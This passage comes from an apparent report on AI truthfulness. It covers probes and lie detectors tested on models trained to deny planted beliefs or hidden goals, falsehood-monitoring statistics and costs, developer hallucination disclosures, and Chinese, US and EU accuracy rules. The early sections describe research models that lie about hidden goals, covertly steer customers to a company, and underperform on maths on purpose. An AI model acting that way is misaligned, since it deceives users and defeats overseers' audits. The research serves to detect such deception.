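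Under the FIBS definition, both "I am Qwen" and "I am Gemini" would be knowing falsehoods here. The model counts as believing that it is Qwen on the first ground, because its context identifies it as Qwen, and as believing that it is Gemini on the third, because it learned that in training. Any one ground is enough, so each statement contradicts something the model believes. A rule that adopted the definition would have to specify which ground takes priority, and giving priority to the context would fit what Smith and colleagues observed.

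Other false answers may be closer to reflexes. An opossum plays dead when threatened without planning to fool anyone, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be doing something similar. The newer definition partly answers this objection, because researchers don't have to show that the model wants Alice to believe anything. But they still have to show that it believes the right answer while giving the wrong one. Smith and colleagues point out that the training may instead have taught the model that the name changes which answer is right.

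We can often tell whether people believe what they say by watching what they do. Someone who says the ice is safe but walks around the pond probably doesn't believe it. When a chatbot that only talks makes two conflicting statements, we have no actions to show us which one it believes. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying systems that also act, such as programming assistants.

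### Models with a planted secret

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at whether models used a belief as evidence that they held it. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One was trained to believe that its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form, "contente". When asked directly whether the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about that, although it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny knowing.

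The researchers tested the gender models on questions outside their training where gender mattered but nobody asked about it. The models behaved as if they held the planted belief in 78% of cases when built on the newer of two base models, and in 60% when built on the older one. Some questions could be answered correctly without relying on the belief, so even a model that held it firmly would have scored below 100%.

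Cooney and colleagues then compared several lie detectors. The scores below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt asked for | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
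| Classifier that uses replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only transcripts in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that developers have repeatedly put training pressure on it by accident, and that models can now do more without writing out their reasoning.

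Training did not cause all of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same denials about gender, the first and third detectors still did badly, so they seem to be bad at detecting this kind of lie. But the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect.

Weak results elsewhere are hard to interpret, since a detector may miss a lie either because it is a bad detector or because the model didn't firmly hold the belief. Cooney and colleagues report that two of the methods in the table had accuracy close to chance in many settings in the original tests on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies. But when they put their own gender questions to a Liars' Bench model trained to believe that its user is male, the model assumed the user was male only 49% of the time.

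Strong results need checking too. An earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

### When the same denial is a lie from only one model

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with seven of the same models and one of their own. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes another model's. The same denial could therefore be a lie from one model and honest from another. No fact-checker could tell the lie from the honest denial by reading the text, because the researchers had removed the written reasoning.

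Their most flexible probe combines activations from six layers and many words. After each denial, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the model once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No". They judged the denial by the difference between the probe's two scores. Taking the difference cancels out anything in the conversation that raises or lowers both scores equally.

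Hollinsworth and colleagues report results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest denial. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two gender models, and 63% for a model trained to underperform on mathematics. The median was about 91%, compared with 75% for both probes in Cooney and colleagues' study. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor had flagged from the model's reasoning and honest denials that it hadn't flagged. This probably removed some of the hardest cases.

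A simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to "No" and "Yes" after the same question, did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 91.3% against the probe's 90.8%. A model trained to deny its goal would probably still answer "Yes", but it might give "No" a slightly higher probability when it was lying. At least for hidden goals, an auditor might therefore need only these two probabilities.

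Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two other kinds of lie. In one test, they kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that changed the answer. Their most flexible probe separated the changed answers from the sincere ones almost perfectly in most of the larger models, but so did the models' own probabilities. The other test used politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. The probes had an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. However, an AI judge labelled these answers by whether it considered them false, so treating the false ones as lies means assuming that the models knew they were false.

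### Two awkward cases

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer users towards renting computers from Bird Labs, a fictional company, when its instructions say that the user is a business customer. It behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. The probe flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

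Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona may not believe it has the goal. If so, a free user who asks about Bird Labs gets a sincere answer from a system that is still steering other customers. Evans and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a developer could give a system a false belief only in certain conversations. An auditor who tested the free version would find nothing, and the answer would not break a rule that judged each statement by what the speaker believed at the time.

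It is unclear whether the model that underperforms on mathematics knew its denials were false. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was right to give a weak signal, because the model may not have believed that it had the goal of underperforming when they asked. A separate tool for interpreting activations supported this, and the probe's AUC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. But a monitor had flagged the denials in the test as lies based on the model's reasoning. Cooney and colleagues had also found that their underperforming models reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

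Both accounts could be right if the belief is active during a maths problem and inactive during an interview. But nobody could test a probe if its designers changed the label whenever the probe's result contradicted it. Cooney and colleagues call the underlying problem circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Probes can therefore be tested only on lies that some other method can already expose.

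### Could a rule about honesty rely on this?

A rule that depends on the speaker's belief is easiest to apply when an inspector can find evidence of that belief without a probe. If the chatbot in the hat shop had just opened the laboratory report, the inspector can see that in the transcript. If it gives the right answer when nobody mentions sales, the inspector can find that out by asking again without mentioning them. A probe would be most useful when there is no document and the system lies in every conversation, but nobody can easily check the probe's result in those cases.

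A probe that works on the lies we can verify still gives some evidence about the rest. Courts also rely on indirect evidence to infer what people believed. The FIBS probes learned mostly from contradictions visible in the text, yet they detected many denials that looked identical to honest ones. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that detectors will be one useful tool among several in an audit, and a strong hope that they will support claims such as being 95% sure that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the strong hope well out of reach. The later FIBS results make the weak hope more realistic but don't establish the strong one, because they come mostly from the same few models, none of which had been trained to evade the probes.

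A certifier could therefore reasonably treat a high probe score as grounds for investigating a system, but not as proof that the system stated something it knew was false. The certifier would also need access to the model's activations, and a developer with something to hide has little reason to grant it.

A lie detector cannot catch a false statement that the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. A chatbot that learned a wrong date from a misprint would therefore pass. A model that invents a date may have no stable belief to contradict, and the MASK benchmark would not count its answer as a lie either. In both cases, only checking the date against the historical record would reveal the error.

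## Can a deployed system be monitored for falsehoods at full scale?

A company can compare its chatbot's statements with the record by testing the chatbot before release, checking a sample of real conversations afterwards, checking every answer before the user sees it, or investigating when someone complains. Each task requires different things from the checker.

| Task | Time available | What the checker must see | How accurate the checker must be |
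|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Days or weeks | The system, and prompts like those real users will write | Right on average, with a known error rate |
| Sampling live conversations | Days or weeks | Stored conversations, with the users' consent | Right on average, with a known error rate |
| Blocking in real time | Seconds | Every answer, and evidence about each claim | Very few false alarms, since each one removes a true statement |
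| Judging complaints | Weeks or months | The disputed answer, and the information the system had | As accurate as possible, since a penalty may depend on one verdict |

Evans and colleagues use "certification" for testing a system before release and "adjudication" for judging complaints about it afterwards. Complaints come from real use, so they can expose problems that testing missed. But users complain only about falsehoods they notice, so a company that counted complaints would miss its chatbot's most convincing errors.

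### When falsehoods are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's claims are false, and that a filter flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. These figures are invented, but the filter sounds respectable. Here is what it would do with 10,000 claims:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False claims** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **True claims** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

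Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims are false, or about 15%. The filter makes most of its mistakes on true claims because they outnumber false ones 99 to 1.

The problem looks worse when measured by whole answers. Answers in JSFactCheckBench contained 11.3 claims on average. If errors occur independently, about half the answers of that length would contain at least one flagged claim, but only about 11% would contain a falsehood.

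Some real filters are less accurate than this. NewsBench's AI judge missed about a quarter of false claims and wrongly flagged about a quarter of true ones. At those error rates, only 3% of flags would be right if 1% of claims were false. The judge should raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use, though, because claims there are probably easier to judge.

A designer can reduce false alarms by having the filter flag a claim only when its confidence is very high. Suppose it catches 40% of false claims and flags 0.1% of true ones. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 of them false, it would flag 40 false claims and about 10 true ones, so 80% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 60 falsehoods. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a filter that deletes sentences, especially if the company looks for the other 60 by sampling. When the filter's confidence is lower, the chatbot could search again or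 warn the user.

### How many claims does an auditor need to check?

An auditor who only wants to know how often a chatbot states falsehoods doesn't have to check everything. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 independent claims and finds no falsehoods. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, finding no falsehoods in n claims gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

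Measuring a low rate precisely takes far more work. To estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within a fifth (between 0.08% and 0.12%) with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000 claims.

Both calculations assume that claims are independent, but mistakes in the same answer tend to occur together. If each answer contains 11 claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.1 (an invented figure), the auditor needs to check about twice as many claims. Checking only one claim per answer avoids this increase but requires more answers.

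A filter that raises many false alarms can still help to estimate the rate of falsehoods if the auditor knows how often it errs. In the example above, the filter flags 5.85% of claims. Subtracting the 5% that it would flag even if every claim were true, and dividing by 0.90 − 0.05, gives the correct rate of 1%. But if the auditor wrongly believes that the filter flags 4% of true claims, the same calculation gives 2.2%, and if the auditor believes it flags 6%, the estimate is negative. When falsehoods are rare, a small mistake about the filter's false-alarm rate can therefore shift the estimate by more than the true rate of falsehoods.

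An average also doesn't show how bad the worst answers are. Evans and colleagues suggest having software or people try to provoke severe falsehoods. They doubt that any system like today's could avoid every negligent falsehood under such testing. It might be more realistic to require that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. Evaluators could test this with truthfulness amplification, by having software ask the follow-up questions.

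### What would it cost?

Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for human checking. At that rate, checking an answer with 11.3 claims would cost about $85, and checking a million such answers a day from a hypothetical chatbot would cost about $85 million a day.

Sampling is much more affordable. Checking 96,000 claims at the same price would cost $720,000, but the annotators could label only about 62% of claims as supported or refuted, so an auditor who wanted 96,000 definite verdicts would need to check about 156,000 claims, at a cost of nearly $1.2 million. That is a lot for a university but not for a large AI company.

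The price of automated checking depends on the model and the search engine, so the prices used here are only assumptions. Niwa and colleagues gave their models up to about 6,000 characters of evidence per claim, which is roughly 1,500 tokens (the word fragments developers charge for) in English. At $2 per million tokens, reading that evidence would cost 0.3 cents. If a search costs 0.5 cents and the remaining steps cost 0.2 cents, the total is one cent per claim, or about 11 cents per answer. Automated checks for the chatbot with a million answers a day would then cost about $113,000 a day.

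People would still have to review the flagged claims. If the filter flagged 5.85% of claims, as before, and each review cost $7.50, the reviews would cost about $5 million a day, 44 times as much as the automated checks. Reducing false alarms would therefore save more money than making the filter cheaper to run.

At least one company already monitors a large share of its traffic automatically, though for misaligned behaviour, such as exceeding the user's permission, rather than for falsehoods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". A monitor can often recognise misaligned behaviour from the record of what the model did, whereas a wrong date may look normal until someone looks it up.

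### What developers disclose about factual errors

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model and the tests run on it. OpenAI's recent cards describe tests of factual accuracy based on real ChatGPT conversations. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an AI grader with web access checks the model's responses for errors. OpenAI then calculates the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of responses that contain at least one error.

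The test uses three sets of prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts. The second comes from conversations in which users reported an error by an earlier model. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

Absolute error rates are available second-hand for some earlier models. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI used prompts designed to resemble real conversations and found these rates:

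| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.2 is about seven times as high when measured by response instead of by claim. A company that wanted to look good could quote the per-claim rate, and a critic could quote the per-response rate.

When error rates are this low, the grader's mistakes can greatly distort the reported rate. If the grader catches 90% of false claims but also flags 0.5% of true ones, a reported rate of 0.8% means that only about 0.3% of claims are false. If it misses half of the false claims and never flags a true one, the same reported rate means that 1.6% are false. The GPT-5.5 Instant card's section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agrees with human checkers, so readers can't tell how to correct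 the reported rate.

Most of the newer figures are comparisons between models:

| New model (2026) | Compared with | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | On conversations users had flagged, claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" and 3% fewer responses had an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes questions, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on flagged conversations |
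| GPT-5.6 Sol (August version) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 60% lower error rates on all three sets of prompts |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "Substantially fewer" errors on flagged conversations |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the third from its *GPT-5.6* (2026). The percentages in the second row come from a summary of an article by the journalist Jay Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and Astra cards that the tests do not measure error rates in ordinary use, because the prompts were chosen to be difficult.

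GPT-5.5's claims can be 23% more likely to be correct only if the older model's were correct less than 82% of the time, so OpenAI may have meant that the error rate per claim fell by 23%. OpenAI attributes the much smaller improvement in responses to GPT-5.5 making more claims in each one. For example, if a model makes ten claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, 40% of its responses will contain an error. If its successor reduces that chance to 3.85% but makes 13 claims per response, 40% of its responses will still contain an error.

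Testing on flagged conversations also gives new models an advantage, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *GPT 5.5*, on thezvi. If two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes, the second will look better on a test built from the first one's failures. The Astra card adds a more specific measure of whether the new model repeats the exact error the user reported. This helps show whether OpenAI has fixed known errors, but it does not detect new ones.

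Anthropic has published results for Claude Mythos Preview on fixed sets of questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important subjects. On ECLeKTic, a multilingual test created by Google, it answered 12.1% of questions wrongly. These scores are percentages of questions, so they are not comparable with the percentage of claims in ChatGPT conversations that are wrong.

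A "hallucination rate" can be calculated over only some of the questions a model was asked. The newsletter karozieminski explains that GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% on one benchmark, even though it answered 57% of the questions correctly, because the rate measures how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. If the denominator is the 43% of questions that it didn't answer correctly, the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined about 6%.

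### Replaying old conversations

A company can test a new model under conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying past conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each conversation off at a certain point and have the new model write the next response. They argue that ordinary safety tests cover too little, don't resemble real use and are usually easy for a model to recognise as tests.

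For its Deployment Simulation, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, including lying about the use of tools. According to The Decoder, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were wrong by an average factor of 1.75. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, an error of that size would mean predicting about 1.75 or 0.57 in 1,000.

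These results concern bad behaviour in general, so they don't show how well the method would predict factual errors. OpenAI says the technique could measure any property of a deployed model. A factual check would still need a grader that finds evidence for each claim, and the replay would not make that grader more accurate.

Replaying also has a limit in long conversations, because the user's messages after the first were replies to the old model. If the new model would have answered the first question differently, the user might have asked a different second question.

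Outside auditors could try the same thing with public data. The Daily Pac reports that when OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average prediction error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat predictions still identified the better of two models more often than chance. This accuracy may be enough to detect a large deterioration, but not to certify that a chatbot's error rate is below 1 in 1,000.

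### What monitoring can't see

Some claims concern private facts. Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and the chatbot says that she can leave with a month's notice. A search engine can't confirm this, and a human checker can't either without seeing the lease.

Protecting the user's privacy can make the check less reliable. When OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.5, its software classified more cases as "fabricated facts". OpenAI suspected that some were false alarms caused by the removal of identifying details. For example, if the software had deleted the landlord's name from the lease, a correct answer that mentioned a landlord might look invented.

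Requiring consent can also bias the sample. OpenAI's simulation included only users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. Suppose that 20% of users refuse, perhaps because they ask about their health or legal problems, and that 3% of the claims they receive are false. If the rate for everyone else is 1% and both groups receive equally many claims per person, the overall rate is 1.4%, but the company would measure 1%. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a system's first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, which would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

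A developer can't sample conversations that never reach its servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on a private computer. The developer can test the model before releasing it, but a user can then retrain it or connect it to an unreliable database, and no one else may ever see the resulting answers. A rule could require a business that offers such a model to the public to keep records, but it would not cover people who run the model for themselves.

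Anyone who can use a system that runs on a company's servers can send it test questions, but inspecting its training, activations or real conversations requires the company's cooperation. Evans and colleagues also note that a developer might give the certifier one system and the public another. They knew of no general way for a user to verify which software a remote computer is running without trusting some part of that computer's hardware or software.

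They suggest running certified systems on a trusted third party's machines, or auditing companies occasionally and withdrawing certification from any that cheat. A company could also attach a cryptographic signature to its system's statements. The signature would make it hard for the company to deny that a statement came from its system, but it would not show that the statement was true or that the company had used the certified model.

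### Using cheap checks to predict an expensive one

Evans and colleagues propose a tiered scheme to make thorough checking affordable. Free public software could check any mildly suspicious statement by predicting what a full investigation would conclude. Only the most difficult cases would reach a full investigation. Evaluators would move a case up a tier if the prediction was very uncertain, or if someone, such as the system's owner, was willing to pay.

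In an invented example, 1% of a million claims are false. Each automated check flags 90% of the false claims it processes and 5% of the true ones, and the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

| Stage | Claims checked | Price per claim | Total cost | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast automated check | 1,000,000 | $0.01 | $10,000 | 9,000 of 58,500 (15%) |
| Slower automated check with more evidence | 58,500 | $0.50 | $29,250 | 8,100 of 10,575 (77%) |
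| Three human checkers | 10,575 | $7.50 | $79,313 | Depends on the checkers |

The total is about $119,000, compared with $7.5 million for having people check everything. The saving depends on the second check correcting the first one's mistakes. If both used similar models and the second repeated the first one's verdicts, all 58,500 flags would reach the human checkers, whose work would cost about $439,000.

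Few cases would reach a full investigation, so Evans and colleagues think that each investigation could use a panel of specialists, or a jury of randomly chosen people with enough time to learn about the subject, and produce a detailed report. If people had good reason to trust these investigations and could see that the cheaper checks predicted their results well, they would have reason to trust those checks too.

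That argument works only if someone measures the predictions on the right claims. In the example, the two automated checks pass 1,900 false claims, which investigators would never find if they looked only at flagged claims. They therefore also need to investigate a random sample of the claims the software passed. About one in 940 of the claims passed by the first check is false, so a sample of 100 would probably contain no false claims. An auditor would have to check several thousand to learn much about what the software misses. Random selection also makes it harder for a developer to benefit from training its system to fool the public software, because the developer can't know which of the resulting falsehoods will reach a human investigator.

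## Who decides what counts as false, and what have governments required?

In Evans and colleagues' tiered scheme, the cheaper checks are meant to predict the verdicts of a panel or jury at the top tier. Whoever appoints that panel would have considerable power over what chatbots tell people. Several governments already require AI systems to be truthful or accurate in some sense, though few have given anyone the job of deciding whether a particular answer is false.

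### China's draft and what replaced it

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. They required generated content to be "true and accurate" and providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data. Read literally, they would have prohibited a chatbot from giving the wrong year for the Fair Labor Standards Act.

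The final measures, in force since August 2023, are much less strict. Providers must take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their systems generate, taking into account the type of service. This is a duty to try, which is consistent with the Hangzhou court's ruling. The court dismissed the claim about the invented campus partly because the company had taken reasonable care. The measures still prohibit "false and harmful information", but they don't define "false".

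Technical standards come closer to a definition. A document issued in early 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks that providers must test for. One is inaccurate content, defined as content seriously at odds with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. This risk applies to services with high safety needs, such as medical information. The reference to "mainstream understanding" partly defines truth by consensus. The claim that continents move would probably have failed this test in 1930, because most geologists rejected it at the time.

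The 2024 document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% must be acceptable. Only 20 questions in the bank have to be about inaccurate content. In a bank of 2,000 that is 1%, so a chatbot could fail all of them, pass everything else and score about 99%. The document lists false and harmful information as a separate risk, among violations of "core socialist values" such as subversion and separatism, and requires at least 50 questions on each risk in that group.

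Providers can carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, and services that could influence public opinion must register with the regulator. In 2025 the regulator also ran a campaign against the misuse of AI, including its use to create rumours. So China enforces its rules mostly through registration and campaigns like this one. The pass mark is weak evidence of how often a chatbot's ordinary claims are false.

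### "Truth-seeking" models for the American government

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". Truth-seeking requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

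That last requirement resembles the rule Evans and colleagues propose for unsettled questions. But the order defines "agency" and "LLM" without defining "truthful", and its examples do little to clarify the term. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers in its pictures, which could mislead someone about history. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, but a refusal is not a false statement. A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, which is a moral judgement that most versions of a falsehood standard would exempt.

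Agencies learned how to apply the order from the budget office's guidance, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Before buying a model, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary card describing the model, the system or its data
- resources that help users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

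An agency that wants more information can ask how the vendor's training affects factual accuracy, what the system's standing instructions are, and how the model scores on tests of honesty or accuracy. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal government. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

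Under this arrangement, officials judge documents written mostly by the vendor, and nobody has to check whether the model's answers are true. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can still end the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the system. No agency appears to have publicly ended a contract because a model was untruthful.

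A vague rule can influence vendors even if no contracts are terminated. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* argues that undefined terms invite political reinterpretation, and asks whether a model that criticised Trump would break the new requirements. A later president could replace the order's list of "ideological dogmas" without changing its sentence about truth.

### Altering "truthful outputs"

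In December 2025, on the day the budget office issued its guidance, Trump signed an order about state laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The order cited a Colorado act, since revised, that required companies to avoid discriminatory results, and claimed that the act might force models to produce false results.

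It isn't obvious what a false result would be. A model may estimate that a job applicant has a 60% chance of staying for two years. Such estimates can be well or badly calibrated, so changing them to satisfy a law could make them less accurate. But "interview this applicant" is a recommendation, so a company that changes it doesn't make a true statement false.

The commission responded in July 2026 with a draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the draft assumes that AI companies have led people to expect truthful and accurate answers. A company could therefore be deceiving its customers if it steers a system towards an objective they didn't request and wouldn't expect, such as correcting what the developer sees as historical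 injustices in the facts. Complying with a state law would not be a defence. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

The draft exempts hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology, though a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they occur. The commission's proposal therefore differs from a rule against negligent falsehoods. Suppose two chatbots give 1936 as the date of the act, one because it relied carelessly on a bad website and the other because its developer secretly trained it to. Evans and colleagues could count both answers as negligent, while the draft is aimed only at the second. The draft could also cover a chatbot that its developer had secretly trained to mention only one side's evidence on minimum wages, even if every sentence was true.

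To apply the draft, an investigator has to find out why a system gave an answer. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* points out that the commission has no test to tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Investigators can demand internal messages or training instructions, which might show a hidden aim. It would be harder to establish what the system would have answered without the steering, because developers train every chatbot to prefer some answers to others, so there is no neutral version to compare it with. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also objects that the draft misunderstands both how AI systems are built and what "accurate" means.

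Other critics object to the commission acting as judge. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the draft would violate the First Amendment by making the commission an arbiter of which outputs are accurate enough. IAPP's *A view from DC* asks where the standard for truth would come from. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, argues that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a law that protects consumers. Arnold & Porter expect the commission to answer that it is only policing misleading commercial statements. That answer would be convincing if a company had promised neutrality in its advertisements, but less so if the commission had inferred the promise from how companies generally describe their products.

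The FTC says it voted 2–0 to seek comments. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS later reported that the commission had not finalised the draft or said when it would.

The commission's completed cases mostly concern what companies claimed about their AI. Sayyed (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, lists actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado as ordinary uses of the law. Workado had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the commission said it was only 53% accurate in tests on general text. Such a claim is unusually easy to judge because it includes a number and anyone with a suitable set of texts can repeat the test.

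In an earlier case that went further, the commission acted against Rytr, whose software could write customer reviews full of details the user had never supplied. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* describes how the commission later set aside its order, after the administration's AI plan called for a review of past orders that burdened innovation. The commission has therefore moved away from penalising a company for what its tool could generate, but it still pursues companies for what they claim their tools can do.

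### What "accuracy" means in European law

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data, and people can demand a correction. The law covers only information about people, so it would apply to a false date of birth but not to a false date for an act of Congress. Whether data counts as accurate depends partly on what the company uses it for.

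The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints about ChatGPT under this principle. In 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but could not correct the date. In 2025 noyb complained to the Norwegian authority about a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to anyone who knew him.

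OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Such a warning helped it in the Georgia libel case but may help less under European data protection law. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in 2024 that warnings are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle, since people are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about individuals as accurate. These authorities can order corrections and impose large fines, so they are among the few public bodies that could rule on a particular false output. Neither complaint appears to have produced a published finding on accuracy.

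National authorities have instead issued a lot of advice. Li and colleagues report that the Swedish authority recommends retrieving documents before answering, setting confidence thresholds and having people review outputs. A report for the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, suggests measuring the accuracy of AI agents on the whole task and on each step. Li and colleagues worry that regulators who rely so heavily on accuracy will overlook answers that are accurate but one-sided.

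The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses "accuracy" in a different sense. Systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must include that level and how the provider measured it. The act does not define accuracy. For a screening tool, it might mean the share of applicants in a test set that the tool sorts into the right category. These requirements do not yet apply, and they would not normally cover a general chatbot's answer about the minimum wage.

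### An advertised hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%. Texas's attorney general investigated under the state's consumer protection law and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The company settled in September 2024. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them.

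To support a rate this low with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors. Someone would also have to define "severe". Two doctors might disagree about whether it includes giving the wrong dose of a drug that the patient has already stopped taking.

The settlement lets the company choose its own definition as long as the company discloses it. This avoids making the attorney general an authority on medicine, and it gives hospitals a figure they can test. But a company could define "severe" so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies, and a hospital would notice only if it read the definition.

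The table compares these rules.

| Rule | Does it define falsity? | Who judges? | What has happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures | No, though a standard refers to common sense and mainstream understanding | Providers test themselves, and the regulator oversees registration | Registration, and campaigns against misuse |
| US federal procurement | No | Agencies, mostly from vendors' documents | New contract terms, but apparently no public termination |
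| The FTC's draft | No | The commission, then the courts | Not final; earlier cases concerned advertised performance |
| EU data protection | Only as inaccurate personal data | National authorities, then the courts | Complaints and guidance, but apparently no published finding on noyb's complaints |
| EU AI Act | No | Providers first, then market regulators | The accuracy duty does not yet apply |
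| The Pieces settlement | The company must define its own measure | The attorney general or an independent auditor | One settlement, without a fine |

Most of these rules regulate what a company does or promises. They are much easier to enforce than rules that require judging whether each answer is true, but they may not help someone harmed by a particular falsehood.

### The state or the developer?

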